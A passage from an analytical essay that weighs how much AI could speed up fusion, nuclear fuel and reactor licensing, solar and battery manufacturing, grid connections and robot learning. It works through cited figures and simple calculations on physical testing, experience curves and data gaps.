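Six papers in three months on a question open since 1967 are good evidence that theory is speeding up. They help reactor engineers mainly by providing cases with known answers, which give them a better way to test design software. Stellarator programs often assume the half-turn symmetry to halve their computation, and programmers had no exact formulas for testing them without it until Issan and colleagues provided some.

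Landreman also finds it reassuring to know for certain that strongly asymmetric fields with perfect surfaces exist. But engineers built stellarators without this proof, and Wendelstein 7-X in northern Germany has been confining plasma since 2015. The papers don't show whether real coils could produce these fields, whether the plasma would be stable in them, or whether they would confine the fast helium nuclei.

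### Plasmas that no tokamak has produced

In a power plant, the plasma has to supply most of its own heat. The helium nuclei produced by fusion stay in the magnetic field and pass their fifth of the fusion energy to the plasma. At a gain of 10, they provide two thirds of the heat, and external heating provides the rest. In JET's best experiment, they provided about 12%. Records from past tokamaks therefore contain no examples of a plasma that mostly heats itself, and an AI trained on them has to extrapolate.

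Researchers can't simply collect the missing examples by causing more disruptions, because a single bad one in a very large tokamak could melt part of the wall. Some knowledge carries over between machines. In 2019, a team led from Princeton trained a disruption predictor on DIII-D and tested it on JET, and its predictions improved when the team added data from a small number of JET experiments to the training set. SPARC's operators could likewise start at low power and retrain their models on new data as they raise it. Good models should help them reach full power in fewer steps, but the operators can't begin this process until SPARC is built.

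A power plant will also give the software less data. NIF records a typical shot with around 20 instruments chosen from more than 120, according to the American Nuclear Society, and today's tokamaks also carry many sensors. Many of these instruments wouldn't survive for long near the plasma of a power plant.

### Neutrons and the wall

Steven Cowley, then head of Britain's fusion laboratory, said in a 2011 interview that the main barrier to affordable fusion power was finding a material that could withstand the neutrons (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is fusion power going to work out?*, 2011). That barrier remains. When a fast neutron hits an atom in a steel wall, it knocks the atom out of place, and that atom displaces others. Most of the displaced atoms settle back into gaps, but some damage remains, and over years the steel swells and becomes brittle. Neutrons also turn some atoms into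 helium, which collects in bubbles.

Engineers measure the dose in displacements per atom (dpa), the number of times neutrons have knocked the average atom out of place. The wall of a fusion plant would receive roughly 10 dpa in a year of full operation, and more in some designs. No existing source can deliver such doses with neutrons of the right energy. European countries are therefore building IFMIF-DONES, a materials-testing facility in southern Spain listed in Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026). Its accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei at flowing liquid lithium to release neutrons similar to those from fusion. The facility is planned to start in the 2030s and deliver about 20 dpa a year in a space smaller than a drinks can.

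The length of the test, in years of running time, is the dose that a wall must survive divided by 20. The last column is based on the accelerator running 70% of the time.

| Dose the wall must survive | Years in a plant at 10 dpa a year | Running time in the test | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dpa | 2 | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 50 dpa | 5 | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 100 dpa | 10 | 5 years | 7.1 years |

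If tests began in 2035, the first samples would reach 100 dpa in 2042. If those samples failed and an AI designed a better alloy the same day, samples of the new alloy would not reach 100 dpa until 2049.

The test damages the steel only twice as fast as a power plant would, but even that can make the results misleading. Displaced atoms need time to drift back into gaps, and doubling the rate of damage halves the time they have. Swelling depends on both this rate and the temperature. Most samples are also small, free of welds and held at a steady temperature, conditions that may not hold in a real wall. ARC, the power plant CFS plans to build after SPARC, would run in 15-minute pulses, according to Slashdot's *Commonwealth Fusion Makes the Physics Case For Its 400 MW Reactor*. Its wall could heat up and cool down as many as 35,000 times a year.

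Researchers who expect more from AI can reply that they don't have to wait for IFMIF-DONES. Ion beams can deliver 100 dpa within days, though only to a layer a few micrometres deep. Fission reactors can irradiate thicker samples, but their slower neutrons produce much less helium in steel for the same dose. An AI could combine both kinds of data with simulations of individual atoms to predict which alloys are likely to fail. IFMIF-DONES can hold hundreds of tiny samples at once, so if a shortlist based on these predictions contained one good alloy, a single seven-year round might be enough.

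Engineers can also make the wall easier to replace, so it doesn't have to last as long. The original ARC design, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2015, has magnets that open so a crane can lift out the whole inner vessel. A wall that only has to survive 20 dpa needs little more than a year in the test source, and engineers can learn from each used wall how to improve the next. But the plant loses output each time it shuts down for a replacement. At 10 dpa a year, such a wall lasts two years. If a replacement takes three months, the plant can run 89% of the time, and if it takes six months, 80%. Unplanned failures would reduce this further. Mohamed Abdou, an emeritus professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, has said that a failure in the plasma chamber could force a full shutdown and months of repairs, according to TechSpot.

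### Tritium and exhaust heat

Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so almost none exists in nature. The world's civilian stock is about 25 to 30 kilograms, mostly from a type of fission reactor. A plant with 1,000 MW of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, so it would have to make its own tritium. To do this, it would surround the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which can turn into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron.

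The margin for breeding enough tritium is narrow, because each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron. Some neutrons escape or hit the wrong atoms, so designers add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when hit by a fast one. If the blanket makes 1.05 tritium nuclei for each one burned, the plant gains 2.8 kilograms a year, which also has to cover decay and leaks. At 0.98, it runs short by 1.1 kilograms a year and eventually has to stop. An AI could search thousands of blanket designs for a better ratio, but an error of a few per cent in the simulation could mean that a predicted surplus is really a shortage. TechSpot reports that researchers have so far bred tritium only under laboratory conditions. Testing a complete blanket realistically requires a powerful source of fusion neutrons, most obviously a fusion reactor.

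Heat leaving a tokamak's plasma lands mostly on a narrow band of armoured plates called the divertor. These plates may have to withstand about 10 MW per square metre, 10,000 times the intensity of full sunlight. Engineers can reproduce that heat with electron beams and have built tungsten plates that survive it for a time, but they can't yet reproduce it on plates that neutrons have already made brittle. AI can help by shaping the tiles and adjusting the magnetic field to spread the heat out, which is the purpose of the surrogate for SPARC's wall.

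### Promised dates and actual machines

Investors put $3.8 billion into fusion companies in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to TechSpot. Helion, an American company, has made the most ambitious promise and plans to supply Microsoft with electricity in 2028. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other, compresses them with magnets and recovers electricity directly from the magnetic field as the plasma expands. The website Live in the Future reports that Helion's prototype, Polaris, fused deuterium and tritium at 150 million °C in February 2026, and that Helion began building its power plant, Orion, in July 2025.

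That is progress, but no fusion experiment has yet generated more electricity than it used, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, another summary of the Financial Times report. To keep its promise, Helion must do this, finish the plant and make it run reliably within about two years.

To address the problem of the wall, Helion eventually wants to use deuterium and helium-3, which release far fewer neutrons. Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thought that reactors with neutron-free fuels would avoid the "enormous, probably insurmountable" problems of deuterium and tritium, but he saw no clear way to build one (1983). Helium-3 also needs higher temperatures to fuse, and it is so scarce that Helion has to make its own.

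CFS has a less extreme schedule. It plans for ARC to deliver 400 MW to the grid, and a panel of 14 experts reviewed the design for the Department of Energy, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*. In 2018, Mumgaard said that CFS could put fusion power on the grid "in 15 years", or by 2033, as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Guardian view on fusion* (2018). The company still aims for the 2030s. But SPARC is about two years late. CFS once expected it to run in 2025 and now plans to complete it in 2027, according to *MIT-Wissenschaftler sagen, dass die Fusion die Energie-Herausforderungen überwinden wird* (2026), from EIKE, a German group that disputes mainstream climate science.

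SPARC also gives a rough idea of how much time faster thinking could save. CFS was founded in 2018 and began building the site in 2021, so construction will take about six of the project's nine years. If AI had done all the earlier work instantly, the project would have gone 1.5 times as fast. That overstates the possible speedup, because CFS spent much of the first three years developing and testing a new kind of magnet.

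Other projects are further from a power plant. Proxima plans to test a full-sized magnet coil in 2027 and to run its demonstration stellarator, Alpha, in 2031. According to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026), the Canadian company General Fusion announced in October 2026 that it had heated a plasma to about 12 million °C. Deuterium and tritium need around eight times that temperature to fuse. ITER, the giant international tokamak in France, has postponed its full tests to 2039, according to Spider's Web's *Fuzja jądrowa to ślepa uliczka. Koniec marzeń o darmowej energii* (2026).

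Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, rules out connecting any fusion plant to the grid in the next five to ten years, Antena 3 reports. He expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most, which no electricity company could sell. Cowley, who now heads the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times he was confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. It would then need about ten years of testing, which puts commercial plants around the middle of the century.

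The companies can fairly argue that ITER has been slow because 34 countries are building it together, so its pace is a poor guide to what a private firm can do. But a private plant would also need Cowley's ten years of testing to find out how long parts last and how often they fail. AI has no data from working fusion plants with which to predict either.

### Would it be cheap enough?

Even a reliable fusion plant has to compete with other sources of electricity. MIT Sloan's *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026) describes a framework, published by MIT researchers in August 2026, that considers the physical inputs needed to sustain fusion together with the cost of building a competitive plant. An ETH Zurich study published in *Nature Energy* in March looked at how quickly that cost might fall.

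Lingxi Tang and her colleagues estimated how quickly fusion power could get cheaper. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so they had no past costs to work from and compared planned plants with existing technologies on unit size, complexity and how much the design must change for each site. Small, simple and standardised products such as solar modules have become cheaper much faster than large, complex ones such as fission reactors. According to Domani's *La fusione nucleare conviene?*, the comparison suggests that fusion's costs will fall by 2 to 8% each time total capacity doubles, while earlier studies had assumed 8 to 20%. In IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, Tang calls her team's estimate the first "evidence-backed range" for fusion.

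The number of plants needed to make fusion competitive depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Suppose the first plant costs three times what buyers will pay. If costs fall by 20% each time the number of plants built doubles, they reach the target after about 30 plants. At 8%, it takes about 9,300 plants. At 2%, it takes 54 doublings, which is impossible in practice.

Mumgaard answered a few days later in an interview with Reuters, which EIKE summarises. He said that the study's team doesn't work on fusion and hadn't contacted him or anyone else building a fusion plant. He also argued that CFS's production speed and falling component costs follow the trends of modern industry, not those of the 1950s or 1960s. His first point isn't quite fair, since the team had asked fusion experts to rate the plants, and nearly all of them agreed that fusion is extremely complex. His second point is stronger,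 because the study's method relies on how past technologies developed and so can't show what would happen if AI helped to make fusion plants smaller, simpler or more alike. CFS also makes its magnets in a factory, where costs may fall much faster than on a building site.

For example, suppose half the cost of the first plant is for factory-made parts, which become 15% cheaper each time the number of plants built doubles, and half is for on-site construction, which becomes 2% cheaper. After ten doublings, or about 1,000 plants, a plant would cost about half as much as the first, and on-site construction would account for 80% of its cost.

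## What sets the pace once an energy design works?

Ordinary fission reactors, solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have worked for decades, so the open physics questions that hold up fusion don't apply to them. A company with a new version of one of these still has to prove it is safe, get permission, build factories and connect the result to the grid. These steps take most of a decade for a reactor, while a solar manufacturer can bring out several new versions in that time.

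### One reactor, step by step

The Xe-100, a small gas-cooled reactor designed by the American company X-energy, went through several of these steps in 2025 and 2026. The chemicals company Dow may build four of these reactors at its site in Seadrift, Texas, to supply steam and 320 MW of electricity.

The fuel consists of uranium particles coated with layers of carbon and ceramic that hold in the radioactive products. X-energy packs them into pebbles the size of billiard balls. Its fuel subsidiary has run a pilot production line since 2016, according to TRISO-X (2026). In November 2025, Idaho National Laboratory began a 13-month irradiation of 16 pebbles in its test reactor, according to the Department of Energy's *X-energy Begins First Irradiation Tests of Advanced Nuclear Fuel Pebbles* (2025). X-energy calls the test "largely confirmatory" because government laboratories had spent many years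 testing similar particles. A fuel without that history would need much longer testing. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination* says the laboratory plans a second irradiation even for X-energy's fuel.

Irradiated fuel is so radioactive that it has to cool for months before anyone can cut it open by remote control and look for cracks and swelling. Lightbridge (2026), another fuel developer, took samples out of the same test reactor on 6 May and expected their examination to begin later in the year. Clean Core Thorium Energy's *CCTE's Thorium Fuel Demonstrates Unprecedented Fuel Performance* (2026) describes a batch of fuel that passed its irradiation target in 2025. The detailed results came out in October 2026, when one of the batch's four rods had still not been fully examined.

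Dow's subsidiary applied for a permit to build a small modular reactor plant in Texas in March 2025 and received it in November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). But Dow hasn't decided whether to build the plant. It may make a preliminary investment decision in 2027, start construction later in the decade and start the reactors in the early 2030s. It needs a separate licence to operate them.

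TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming is further along. The company applied for a permit in March 2024, received it in March 2026 and expects to finish construction at the end of February 2031, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. The whole process would take 83 months. Immediate approval would still have left 59 months of building, making the project 1.4 times as fast. Even that overstates the gain, because TerraPower could begin work on the non-nuclear parts before it had the permit.

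### More than a billion panels a year

Manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts (GW) of solar modules in 2025, or more than a billion panels at about 600 watts each. A factory with an output of 5 GW a year makes about 23,000 panels a day. Its engineers can change one setting on one production line in the morning and compare thousands of panels the next day. If the change was a mistake, they have lost a day's output from that line. A reactor designer may have to wait for the next plant to test a similar idea.

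Larger changes need new machines or a new factory. If a factory takes two years to build and equip, and each one draws on the experience of the last, a company can build five in a decade while its competitors try other versions. Between about 2015 and 2024, the solar industry replaced its standard silicon cell twice. At Natrium's pace, a team that waited for one reactor to be finished before applying to build the next would complete one reactor in a decade and be less than halfway through the second.

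These quick rounds improve only what a factory can measure quickly, such as efficiency and visible defects. A weakness that appears after eight years outdoors could be in billions of panels before anyone notices it.

Even a small product can be hard to manufacture at scale. The Swedish company Northvolt built a battery plant that was meant to make 16 gigawatt-hours of cells a year. In 2023 the plant made less than 1% of that, although other companies were already making similar cells by the million. Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025.

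### The experience curve

In 1936, the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Many other products have followed a similar pattern, now called the experience curve or Wright's law:

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^d, where d = log₂(cumulative production / starting cumulative production)

Here r is the fall in cost per doubling and d is the number of doublings. If r is 20%, the cost drops to 80% of its starting value after one doubling, 64% after two and 51% after three. After ten doublings it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A 90% cost cut therefore takes about ten doublings, so cumulative production has to grow roughly a thousandfold (2¹⁰).

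The measured rates differ widely. Solar modules show a fall of about 26% per doubling, according to the industry's roadmap. For lithium-ion cells, Ziegler and Trancik (2021) found a fall of 20% per doubling between 1992 and 2016. For nuclear plants, the estimates reviewed by Rubin and colleagues (2015) ranged from a 6% fall to a rise.

| Technology | Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
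|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 26% | 5% of the start |
| Lithium-ion cells | 20% | 11% |
| Nuclear plants, highest estimate | 6% | 54% |
| Nuclear plants, lowest estimates | none (costs rose) | over 100% |

Reactors in France and the United States became more expensive as builders gained experience, while South Korea, which built similar designs repeatedly, seems to have cut its costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced 72% of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering services and site supervision. Much of this is office work, so AI might help reduce these costs.

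The time a doubling takes depends on how much capacity already exists. Solar capacity grew by 31% in 2025, and at that rate it doubles every 2.6 years. Another 90% cut in module prices would take almost eight doublings, or about 20 years. By then the world would have around 570,000 GW of panels, producing roughly four times as much energy as people now use in all forms. Experience alone is therefore unlikely to cut silicon module prices by another 90%.

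A new product starts with almost no cumulative production, so its first doublings can come quickly. A company that has made 1 MW of tandem solar cells reaches ten doublings at about 1 GW, which one ordinary factory can make in a year. If AI found a manufacturable design, these doublings could start years earlier. But nobody knows in advance whether the new product will get 26% cheaper with each doubling or 6%. Tandem cells also share their glass, frames and silicon with ordinary modules, and those parts have already been through many doublings.

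### Does production cause the fall?

An experience curve shows that costs fell as production grew, but it doesn't establish that the added production lowered costs. Falling costs also raise production, because cheaper solar panels attract more buyers. Research elsewhere may also cut costs over the same period, regardless of how much the factories produce.

The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that the usual data can't separate these effects, and that the standard calculation tends to overstate the effect of production. Nagy and colleagues (2013) had the same difficulty when they compared forecasting rules on 62 technologies. A rule based on cumulative production did only slightly better than one based on time. When production grows at a steady rate, cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, so the two rules give almost the same forecast.

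The Second World War provided a partial test of whether production experience lowers costs, because governments ordered aircraft and ships for military reasons, not because they had become cheap. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) attributed roughly half of the wartime fall in costs to accumulated experience and half to a trend that would have continued without it. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) found that research was the main reason solar modules became cheaper from 1980 to 2001, that larger factories became nearly as important afterwards, and that what workers learned on the job mattered less.

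How much AI could do depends on how much of the fall in costs is caused by production. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, so that a thousandfold rise in production comes with about ten such reductions. If production causes only five of them, it would cut costs by 67% on its own, and research would have to supply the rest. AI could speed up that research without waiting for new factories. If production causes nearly all of the fall, cheaper products have to wait for more factories and customers. The wartime result supports something in between, though evidence from bombers is an imperfect guide to battery costs.

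### Could reactors be more like solar panels?

Some companies want to make reactors small enough to build in factories. Last Energy plans a 20 MW version of the ordinary pressurised-water reactor that would run for about six years before needing a new core, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Nuclear Startup Suing The NRC Is Asking For A Permit* (2026). Fifty of these would match the capacity of one 1,000 MW plant and give the builder more than five doublings in the number of reactors built, compared with none for the single large plant.

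But small plants usually cost more per megawatt. By an engineering rule of thumb, a plant's cost grows with its size to the power of 0.6, so a reactor one fiftieth the size would cost 50^0.4, or about 4.8, times as much per megawatt. If that cost fell by 20% with each doubling of the number built, the small reactor would match the large one after about 130 units. If it fell by 10%, it would need about 30,000. The case for small reactors therefore depends on a learning rate that nuclear power has never shown, though their makers can reply that no one has ever built reactors on a production line.

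Some evidence suggests that small reactors can at least reach testing quickly. An executive order of May 2025 told the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test three new designs by 4 July 2026, according to BWXT (2026), which makes fuel for one of them. Freedom Bunker, not a particularly strong source, indicates that some participants achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by the deadline, though Last Energy did not. World Nuclear News' *TRISO fuel delivered for Kaleidos reactor experiment* (2026) reports that another company, Radiant, had just received the first fuel for a full-power test of its microreactor. Going from an order to a working chain reaction in 14 months is very fast for a new reactor, but it doesn't show that the reactor can produce electricity for years, or at what price.

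### What AI has saved so far

Licensing is an obvious place for AI to help because it requires so much paperwork. TerraPower's application was 14,000 pages long. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool from Everstar had turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licensing document in one day, a task that normally takes a team four to six weeks. An expert reviewed the draft and approved of its quality.

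Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the document was one chapter of an application and that the expert judged it against the standard for a first draft. The tool also had trouble telling a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges, a serious confusion in a safety document. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, says AI can get such work "between 70 and 90% of the way there". An expert has to check the work and remains responsible for it.

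The department's announcement also cites a study suggesting that AI could halve the time needed to write and review such documents. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) estimate that their approach could save at most 50% of the time, but they had only proposed a way to test the AI tool and hadn't yet carried out the test. A saving would be welcome, since they report that the regulator spent over 250,000 staff hours reviewing an earlier reactor, from the company NuScale.

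Regulators have already become faster by means other than AI. They finished Natrium's technical review in under 18 months, nine months ahead of their estimate. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* credits years of meetings before the application, a complete set of documents, and a layout that left less to review by keeping the reactor separate from the turbines. Long Mott's construction permit was the third for an advanced reactor in 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). X-energy's chief executive partly credits reforms that Congress ordered. AI may have helped with some of the paperwork, but none of these explanations depends on it.

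The promised time savings are larger for nuclear fuel. Qualification has historically taken more than 20 years. Faibish and Stanek, in *Special Issue on Accelerated Fuel Qualification*, describe a method that aims to cut this to as few as five. Researchers quickly irradiate small samples to study one process at a time, then use the results to improve simulations so that they need fewer full tests of complete fuel. *Integrating advanced modeling and accelerated testing* estimates that the first stages alone could take five to seven years.

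Clean Core Thorium Energy's samples produced about four times as much power per cubic centimetre as fuel in the Canadian type of reactor they are meant for. The company says in *CCTE Successfully Concludes Thorium Fuel Irradiation, Surpasses 60GWd/MTU Burnup in INL Reactor* (2026) that the last of them yielded more than eight times the energy such reactors normally get from their fuel, in less than two years. This fast irradiation was made possible by a powerful test reactor, not by AI, and as with steel for fusion plants, it leaves atoms less time to move. In fuel, these include gas atoms from fission, which slowly drift and collect in bubbles. *Role of Accelerated Burnup Irradiation Testing in Support of Accelerated Fuel Qualification* (2025) lists the effect of the fission rate on this drift and on the fuel's fine structure among the main unsolved problems.

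AI could help by combining results from fast tests with old data from normal reactors. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can AI help fast track advanced fuels for nuclear reactors?* (2025) describes a way to predict how uranium fuel deforms and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. This might let a developer skip some tests, but the laboratory hasn't shown that any fuel has reached the market sooner because of it.

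Claims about plant design are at an even earlier stage. The director of Idaho National Laboratory told Congress that Prometheus, a project to have AI design and run a reactor, "promises up to fivefold schedule acceleration", according to Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. Westinghouse and Google say their software will make reactor construction more repeatable, according to Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025). Nuclear Engineering International reports that NuScale expects AI to cut the time its staff spend looking for information by up to 80%. An engineer who spends a fifth of her day looking for information would therefore gain at most 16% of her working time.

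In factories, AI can spot defects in camera images and suggest better machine settings. The gain depends on how well the factory already runs. Raising the share of good cells from 90% to 95% increases output by less than 6%. In a new plant that throws away four cells in ten, reaching 90% would increase output by half with no new building. Most published figures for these gains come from manufacturers or companies that sell the software, so it's hard to tell how much of an improvement came from AI and how much came from staff getting used to the machines.

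### Waiting for the grid

A finished power plant earns nothing until it has a grid connection. In the United States, the grid operator first simulates how the new plant would affect the network and decides which lines or substations need upgrading. More than 2,000 GW of projects were seeking a connection at the end of 2025, and projects that began operating that year had spent a median of more than five years in the process, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*.

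The same article describes AI agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that prepare data for these studies. AWS says the agents cut this work at the utility Duke Energy from about two weeks to hours. Two weeks is less than 1% of five years, though the same engineers can now complete more studies. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, uses a Google tool called HyperQ to find the parts of application documents that need attention. PJM (2026) expected the tool to shorten its studies. By August, PJM had accepted 715 projects for study but had not yet evaluated the tool's effect, according to *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (PJM, 2026).

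Grid operators are relying mainly on new rules to connect projects faster. PJM now studies projects in groups and requires developers to pay deposits and prove they control a site, which discourages speculative applications. In November it proposed a single 12-month process for new power plants and large customers such as data centres, which it said "should be twice as fast" as the current one (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*). The operator MISO won approval for changes that it says will spare about 125 GW of projects a delay (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). It is too early to call these reforms a success. In June, the industry group Advanced Energy United praised the operators' progress but found no evidence yet that they were processing requests faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making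 ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*).

Faster grid-connection studies may not produce much more electricity either. Since 2020, PJM has signed connection agreements for about 103 GW. In March 2026, only 23 GW of that was running, and developers had withdrawn another 26 GW. The remaining 54 GW needed nothing more from PJM, but Power Magazine's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW* reports that many of these projects were behind schedule. Developers named permits as their greatest obstacle, and PJM later also cited supply backlogs.

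PJM has an interest in blaming someone else, and its own slow studies may have caused some of the trouble, since prices and permits can change while developers wait. But its fast-tracked projects take years too. In October, PJM approved 2.1 GW of batteries and extra gas power through a fast-track process and expected them to be running by mid-2029 (Howland, 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*).

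### Which delays could AI shorten?

Some of that waiting is for equipment. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for a large transformer, a device that changes the voltage of electricity, and that waits had almost doubled since 2021. At the end of 2025, the turbine maker GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 GW of gas turbines and planned to make about 20 GW a year, so its queue was about four years long.

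| Delay | Recent or planned duration | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiating reactor fuel | 13 months (Xe-100), plus examination | physical work |
| Building a reactor | about 5 years (Natrium) | physical work |
| Large transformer | up to 4 years | factory capacity |
| Large gas turbine | about 4 years | factory capacity |
| Reactor construction permit | 19 to 24 months (Long Mott, Natrium) | rules |
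| American grid connection | median of more than 5 years | rules and physical work |

People who expect AI to speed up energy projects can point out that four of these six delays come at least partly from factories or rules, which people can change. A transformer takes months to make, and buyers spend the rest of the wait in a queue. AI could help design new factories, train their workers and raise their output. It could also draft applications and help regulators check them, both in a fraction of the time this takes now. Solar manufacturers have shown that factories can multiply quickly. By 2025, they had built enough to make twice as many modules as they could sell.

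That overcapacity is also a reason for doubt. Solar companies expanded and then lost money, and turbine makers remember a similar boom whose collapse in the early 2000s left their factories idle. A manufacturer that holds back because it fears orders will stop needs customers who commit to buying for years, not a better factory design. AI companies might be those customers, since data centres account for much of the new demand for power.

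Faster drafting can also move a delay from the applicant to the regulator. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is losing experienced staff and that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs there. The rule in that article may save more time than any drafting tool, because it lets companies reuse test results from government reactor programmes. Opponents fear that the rule will weaken independent checks, but the regulator denies that it will.

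Companies can also save time by overlapping steps. Suppose a reactor needs 13 months of fuel irradiation, a year of examination, an 18-month review and five years of construction. Done in sequence, these steps take 103 months. Running the review alongside the fuel tests cuts the total to 85 months. Starting construction as soon as the permit arrives, before the examination is complete, cuts it to 78 months, which is about 1.3 times as fast as the original sequence. The company then risks learning seven months into construction that the fuel has failed its tests.

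X-energy is taking a risk of this kind. It finished the building for its commercial fuel factory in September 2026, while the pebbles were still in the test reactor, and could then install the equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *Milestone for X-Energy's TRISO-X fuel facility* (2026). An AI that reliably predicted test results would reduce such risks, and more companies might take them. Reliable prediction seems achievable for a familiar fuel with a long record. With a new fuel, the company would be relying on a prediction that no examination has yet confirmed.

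## Can robots learn physical skills as quickly as language models learned to write?

A robot's skills take much less time to test than reactor fuel or a battery. A robot that drops a cup fails within seconds and can try again a minute later, and a hundred robots can practise the same task at once. But robots lack examples to learn from. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but hardly anyone had recorded in comparable detail how people use their hands to wash dishes or plug in a cable.

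### From camera images to movements

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. A robot foundation model instead learns movements from large and varied data, and engineers then adapt it to particular tasks. The most direct way to collect such data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control, for example to fold a towel, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The model learns to predict the robot's next movement from the images at each moment, much as a language model learns to predict the next word of a text.

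The electronics company Xiaomi describes a common design, called a vision-language-action model, in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). A vision-language model, already trained on pictures and text, takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the shoes away". A smaller network uses that model's output and the arm's current position to turn random numbers, in five steps, into a short sequence of small changes in the gripper's position and angle. The robot makes these movements, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

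*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, uses a different design. One network predicts what the cameras will see as the task proceeds, and a second works out which movements would turn the present view into the predicted one. The first can learn from ordinary video, which contains no motor commands. The second can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones, since even a missed grasp shows how a movement changes the view.

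Teleoperation is slow because eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data. Xiaomi therefore collected most of its data without robots, using cameras to record more than 100,000 hours of people doing tasks with handheld grippers. It then used another 10,000 hours or so, mostly from real robots, to adapt the model to robot arms. Developers also use simulated robots and videos of people working with their bare hands. Both are cheaper, but they differ more from data from real robots.

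### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting an equivalent amount of robot data would take about 100,000 years.

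The size of the estimate is reasonable. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, for 100,000 years would read about 12.6 trillion words, roughly the amount a large language model trains on. But human reading speed doesn't show how much a model can learn from an hour of text or an hour of robot experience.

Other ways of counting give very different answers. The essay *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* starts from 2 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and counts each useful camera frame as one token. At ten frames a second, a single robot would need more than 6,300 years to collect that many. But AgiBot's model splits each frame into 24 tokens, so an hour of robot video at the same rate holds 864,000 tokens, about 45 times as many as an hour of reading. Most of these tokens add little information because things like the table and the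 wall look the same in the next frame, while a new sentence usually contains something new.

A robot model may also need less data than a language model because it can start from one that is already trained. Xiaomi's model, for example, didn't have to learn from robot recordings what a shoe looks like. But Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that physical skills are more complex than language and will need more data. The real gap could therefore be much smaller or larger than 100,000 years, and his figure is more useful as a measure of how little robot data existed in 2025 than as a forecast of when robots will catch up.

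The amount of data has grown quickly since then. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to 11 years, and the American company Generalist had collected half a million hours, or 57 years, by April 2026. Generalist's recordings come from people wearing sensors and Xiaomi's mostly from people holding grippers, so neither collection is robot data in Goldberg's strict sense.

A large fleet of working robots could collect far more. If 10,000 robots each recorded 20 hours a day, they would produce 73 million hours in a calendar year, or about 8,300 robot-years. At that rate, they would need 12 years to collect 100,000 robot-years, while a fleet of 120,000 would need one year. Steering 10,000 robots by hand would require 25,000 eight-hour shifts every day, so the robots would have to do most of the work on their own. The work would also have to vary, because recordings of 10,000 robots sorting packages would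 contain almost nothing about cloth, cables or food.

### Will data solve robotics?

Six roboticists debated this question in Atlanta in May 2025, with Goldberg as moderator. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*.

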